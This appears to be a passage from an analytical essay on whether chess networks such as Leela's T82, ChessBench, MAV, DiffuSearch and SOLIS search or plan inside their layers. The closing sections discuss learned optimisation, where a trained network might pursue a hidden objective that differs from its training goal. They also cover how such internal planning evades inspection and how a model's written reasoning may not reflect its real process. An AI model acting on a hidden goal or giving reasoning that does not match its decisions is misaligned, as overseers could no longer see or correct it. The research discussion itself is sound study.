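Other evidence also suggests that the readouts are meaningful. The layer 13 readout plays at 1670 Elo, which would be impossible if the policy head were decoding most of its input wrongly. Keeping certain constant terms that the method normally removes changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also drop solutions. Training a separate decoder for each layer wouldn't resolve the question, because such decoders usually learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide where earlier layers disagree with it.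 The main steering results partly avoid the problem because they use the readout to select the forgotten puzzles but the final output to judge whether steering has recovered them.

### An algorithm that doesn't determine the output

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a network can contain an algorithm without its output following it. Their results establish this in a narrow sense, because T82 often contains information about the winning line that raises the probability of the right move, yet it still plays another one. Finding a mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its move. Of the 32,249 hard puzzles in the combined forgotten and solved sets, 27% were forgotten.

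The word "algorithm" is harder to justify. The evidence for look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles comes from the same kinds of experiment as before, so p.b.'s objection still applies. T82 may have learned one pattern that favours the sacrifice and another that favours caution, with the second usually outweighing the first in the late layers. The patching, probing and steering results could all look the same in that case as they would if T82 were looking ahead.

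Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the ChessBench networks have similar conflicts, because their design is similar. Those networks score each move separately, so such a conflict would show up as too low a win percentage for a sound sacrifice. In at least some games, however, the masters who reviewed them thought the largest network made the opposite error, sacrificing material it should have kept.

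## Where the search takes place

Work resembling search could happen in four places, even though the ChessBench program does not run a tree search when it plays. These places differ in when the computation happens and in whether harder positions can get more of it.

| Place | Work done there | When the cost falls | More for a harder position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Stockfish searches each legal move | Once, before training | No, short of new labels and more training |
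| Layers | The network turns its input into a value or move probabilities | At every evaluation | No |
| Outer step | A program compares the scores of all legal moves | At every move | Only if it searches another ply |
| Written steps | A model writes out future moves, positions or values before it answers | At every move | Yes, up to the length it can handle |

Most of the search in ChessBench happened when Stockfish labelled the training positions, which took about 24 years of engine time. After the opening, almost every position in the network's games is new, so no program has searched it. The network estimates what a search would find, using what it learned from searches of other positions. Stockfish spent the same 50 milliseconds on each label, so hard positions got no extra time even during labelling.

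### What the outer step adds

The ordinary chess program around the network performs the outer step. The amount of work depends on the number of legal moves, which has little to do with how difficult the position is. A player in check may have only three legal moves, so the program needs three evaluations, even though one wrong move may lose the game. A quiet position may need forty evaluations.

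The tournament in the current version of the ChessBench study gives an idea of how much this step helps. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero's network and Leela's T82 in three forms each.

| Network | Policy head, one evaluation | Value head, every legal move | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela's T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Comparing the values of all legal moves added 215 Elo for AlphaZero and 126 for T82. Tree search added another 478 and 440, respectively. The policy and value heads learned from different targets, so looking one ply ahead doesn't account for all of the first gain. Still, comparing legal moves by their values probably contributes a real part of a "searchless" player's strength.

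The program could extend this step by making each legal move and scoring every reply. If each side had thirty legal moves, that would take about 900 evaluations, or 1.7 seconds for the largest ChessBench network at its measured speed. The extra step might catch blunders such as the bishop capture on h3, where a single pawn move won the bishop. But it would be a two-ply search, and about as slow as the Stockfish oracle.

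### How well "without search" fits each player

The state-value player generates the next positions, evaluates them and compares the results, so it is a one-ply search with a very large evaluation function. Ruoss and colleagues use "searchless" more broadly, applying it to AlphaZero's and Leela's value networks, which choose moves in the same way.

The action-value player is harder to classify. Its program never sets up the next position, but the current position and a move determine the next position exactly. The action-value network therefore gets the same information as the state-value network, but must compute the effect of the move in its own layers. Both players then compare all the legal moves.

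Ye and colleagues class both value players as "depth-one search", while a later Google DeepMind study describes the ChessBench networks as playing "without search, looking just a single move ahead". "Without tree search" is accurate for the action-value player if readers don't take it to mean that the player evaluates only the current position.

On Lichess, though, Stockfish chose the move in some clearly won positions.

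The cloning player best fits the description "without searching at play time", because it evaluates the position only once. Any look-ahead during play would have to happen inside the network's layers.

### The limit of a fixed number of layers

The largest ChessBench network does a lot of work in parallel, but the amount of serial work is fixed. Serial work is the longest chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. This chain runs through 16 layers in every position, and neither wider layers nor more legal moves make it longer.

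Stockfish keeps searching deeper until its time runs out, so its chain of calculations has no set length. It can also spend more of its time on the moves that matter. Two versions of Stockfish in the ChessBench tournament show how much this helps. The oracle, which has to spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, was rated 2711. The other version, which could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, was rated 2935. Both took about 1.5 seconds per position, so the 224-point difference comes from how they used the time.

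A limit on the number of layers does not impose the same limit on the number of plies. In the earlier pawn race, comparing two distances gives the same answer as a six-ply search in far fewer steps. A network can also recognise, without working through the moves to mate, that a king and rook beat a lone king. It might also shorten a chain of steps by working on several parts of a line at once. One group of tokens could represent a sacrifice and its forced reply while another represents the mating pattern that follows, and a later layer could join the two.

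The limit matters most when there is no such shortcut because each reply changes what is possible next. A network can then run out of layers before working out the result, while Stockfish can keep searching. Chessformer's accuracy falls on longer mates, as one would expect from this limit, but longer mates may also involve rarer patterns.

None of this rules out search inside the network. Its sixteen layers might be enough to generate a few candidate moves, find a likely reply to each and compare the results.

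"Without search" can therefore mean three different things:

- No search program runs during play. Anyone can check this in the code.
- The network does a fixed amount of serial work on each position. This follows from its design.
- The weights don't carry out any search. Nobody has shown this for the ChessBench networks, and the evidence of look-ahead in T82 is a reason to doubt it.

### Putting planning back

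Several groups have given networks more computation at play time. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, the later Google DeepMind study quoted above, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) ran a tree search around a language model and also trained the model to write out a search itself. Ye and colleagues trained DiffuSearch to predict future positions. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) described an early version of SOLIS, which searches using scores from a learned map of positions.

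| System | Elo without planning | Elo with planning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with MCTS, 100 simulations | 2923 | 2988 | 65 |
| Language model with MCTS, 2,000 simulations | 2923 | 3209 | 286 |
| Language model writing out a search | 2923 | Shown only as a graph | – |
| DiffuSearch, 10,000 training games | 1075 | 1728 | 653 |
| DiffuSearch, 100,000 training games | 1467 | 1995 | 528 |
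| Early SOLIS, six plies | Not measured | 2593 | – |

The size of the gains doesn't show which method is best, because the ratings come from three different scales and the gains are measured from different starting points. DiffuSearch's gain is over a weak cloned network, whereas the language model already compared the legal moves before search was added.

### Search around a language model

Schultz and colleagues' model, MAV (short for multi-action-value), uses the design of Google's Gemini language models and has 2.7 billion weights. They trained it only on board games written as text, including 54 billion action-values for chess. Given a position, MAV lists the legal moves with a value for each and then outputs the best one. It can also write out the position that follows a move. MAV therefore produces intermediate steps before it answers, even without an added search. In their tournament,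 it was rated 2923 and the largest ChessBench network was rated 2926.

Schultz and colleagues use the term "external search" for a setup in which an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls MAV at each new position. MAV supplies the next position, its legal moves and their values, so the search doesn't need a separate chess program to apply the rules. If MAV's output breaks the required format, the search abandons that branch.

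This kind of search can run for as long as the user allows. A search of 100 simulations took about 40 seconds on average and added 65 Elo, while one of 2,000 took about 12 minutes and added 286. Doubling the search from 1,000 to 2,000 simulations still added 52 points. Schultz and colleagues warn that these ratings are inaccurate because the scale was tied to Stockfish's ratings in computer blitz, and MAV with search is far too slow to play blitz. The steady rise is more reliable than the exact figures.

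### Search written out by the model

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees written as text, with values from Stockfish. The model writes down its best moves, follows each one to a new position, lists the replies with their values, and carries the results back to the first move. It does this in a single response, without an outside program directing the search.

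Generating a response token by token gets around the fixed number of layers. Each token passes through all the layers and then becomes part of the input for the next token, so a longer response means more steps in sequence. A network with 16 layers that wrote 1,000 tokens would run through 16,000 layers in sequence.

In one example, MAV first rates a move to d6 highest. After writing out what happens one ply beyond each of its top three moves, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

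The prompt sets how deep and wide the tree should be. In 5,980 test positions, the model produced a tree of the right shape 99.6% of the time. In tests of up to two plies and four moves per position, its playing strength rose with the number of tokens. A harder position can get a larger tree, but only if the person writing the prompt requests one. The training trees went no deeper than three plies, and Schultz and colleagues did not show that the model can write useful trees beyond that.

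They also stopped these games once either side was 1,200 centipawns ahead, so the results don't show how well the model finishes games. They did this because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. The training trees did not favour the quickest win, and ChessBench's labels have the same fault.

### Does DiffuSearch search?

DiffuSearch also writes out future moves and positions, but it revises them all together instead of adding one token after another. In the main experiments, it predicts four moves and the three positions between them. Its eight layers run 20 times per move, for a total of 160 layers in sequence. Looking further ahead mostly required training a separate network, so DiffuSearch can't simply extend its line when a position is hard.

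Ye and colleagues conclude that this "implicit search" can replace explicit search. DiffuSearch finished more than 500 Elo ahead of a cloned network combined with MCTS, whether trained on 10,000 or 100,000 games. But their MCTS was a weak opponent. With 100 simulations, it added 111 Elo to the cloned network trained on 10,000 games and only 2 to the one trained on 100,000. Its value network was poor, and Ye and colleagues think the network's errors built up during the search. By comparison, 400 simulations added nearly 700 Elo to AlphaZero's policy head. The experiment therefore shows only that DiffuSearch beats a search with bad evaluations.

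Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether "search" is the right word. They changed the future moves and positions in the training data and measured how often the network then chose Stockfish's best move.

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7 |
| Random moves, with the positions they really lead to | 39.5 |
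| Stockfish's moves, with the positions they lead to | 41.3 |

Training on random future moves gave about 90% of the benefit, as long as the positions resulted from those moves. Random moves don't teach a network to predict good replies, so most of the gain seems to come from learning how moves change the board rather than from learning the best line. After training on 10,000 games, only about half of the fourth moves in the network's predicted lines were legal, though the predictions improved with more data.

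The gain in strength is still large, but Ye and colleagues measured it only for small networks with little data. DiffuSearch solved 58.5% of the 10,000 ChessBench puzzles after training on 100,000 games. The smallest ChessBench network, trained on 100 times as many games, solved 88.9%. Predicting how the game will continue may help less when the network has enough examples to learn the effects of moves without it.

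### Planning in a learned embedding

SOLIS represents each position by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hamara and colleagues average the embeddings of positions where White has a forced mate, do the same for Black, and subtract:

**a** = **μ**_White − **μ**_Black

A position's score depends on how closely its embedding **z** points in the direction of **a**. The program makes every legal move, embeds the resulting positions, keeps the three with the best scores and continues from those.

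The early version's rating rose from 2115 at two plies to 2593 at six. Each extra ply added less than the one before, with gains of 203, 115, 105 and 55 points. Hamara and colleagues did not test it at one ply, so the 478-point rise measures only the gain from planning beyond two plies.

SOLIS generates future positions with the ordinary rules of chess. Only the scoring happens in the embedding space, although the SOLIS paper describes the whole process of choosing a move as happening there. The score reduces a position to one number, as Stockfish's evaluation function does. SOLIS is therefore a search engine with a learned evaluation and a narrow tree.

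In their later study of SOLIS, Hamara and colleagues matched it against Stockfish with both limited to the same depth. At five plies, the larger SOLIS network won by 107.5 points to 92.5, a margin small enough to be chance over 200 games. Stockfish averaged 338 positions at this depth, which doesn't support their argument that SOLIS, with at most 364, looks at far fewer. The figure of 364 also counts only the positions that SOLIS keeps. To find the best three moves, it has to embed the position after every legal move, about thirty for each of the 121 positions it expands, or roughly 3,600 in total.

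The later study also reports that SOLIS gains 10 to 30 Elo from measuring each position relative to Black's average. The formula for this is

(**z** − **μ**_Black) · **a** = **z** · **a** − **μ**_Black · **a**

The last term is the same for every position, so subtracting it can't change which move scores highest. The reported gain must come from chance or from some difference in the program that the formula leaves out.

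### Look-ahead and learned optimisation

Jenner and colleagues connect their work on T82 to learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They worry that its objective could differ from the one it was trained on, and that the difference might show only in new situations.

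SOLIS, taken as a whole program, has an explicit objective, the vector **a**. Reversing the sign of **a** would make the same search look for ways to lose, without any retraining. The search in Stockfish or AlphaZero could likewise pursue a different goal with a different evaluation function. People wrote the search in these programs, so the optimisation is not learned.

Nobody has found a part of T82 that could be swapped in this way. The experiments found information about future moves, mainly along one line of play. A network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line fails, without ever comparing plans. Even if it compared several lines, it might evaluate them with many separate pieces of chess knowledge instead of one stored goal. Look-ahead in chess therefore doesn't show that a network is a general-purpose optimiser.

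Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 is one. They present their results as proof that a network can learn a complex algorithm when nobody trained it to demonstrate one, and suggest that networks like Leela's could be useful for studying the risks of learned optimisation. They also say the results don't allow immediate conclusions about large language models.

An inspector can't rule out learned optimisation by reading the code that runs a network, either. T82's policy head chooses a move in one evaluation, with no search program, so an inspector who read only that code would have missed the look-ahead inside the network.

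How easy planning is to inspect depends on where it happens. MCTS keeps its tree in computer memory, so a person can read which moves it searched and what value it gave them. MAV's written search is readable too, but Schultz and colleagues point out that the reasoning a language model writes down may not match how it reaches its answer. Researchers could check this by changing a value in the written tree and seeing whether the final move changes. A network that plans inside its layers produces no list of moves to read. Researchers have to find the information with probes and patching, and the information they find may not decide the move, as Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles showed.
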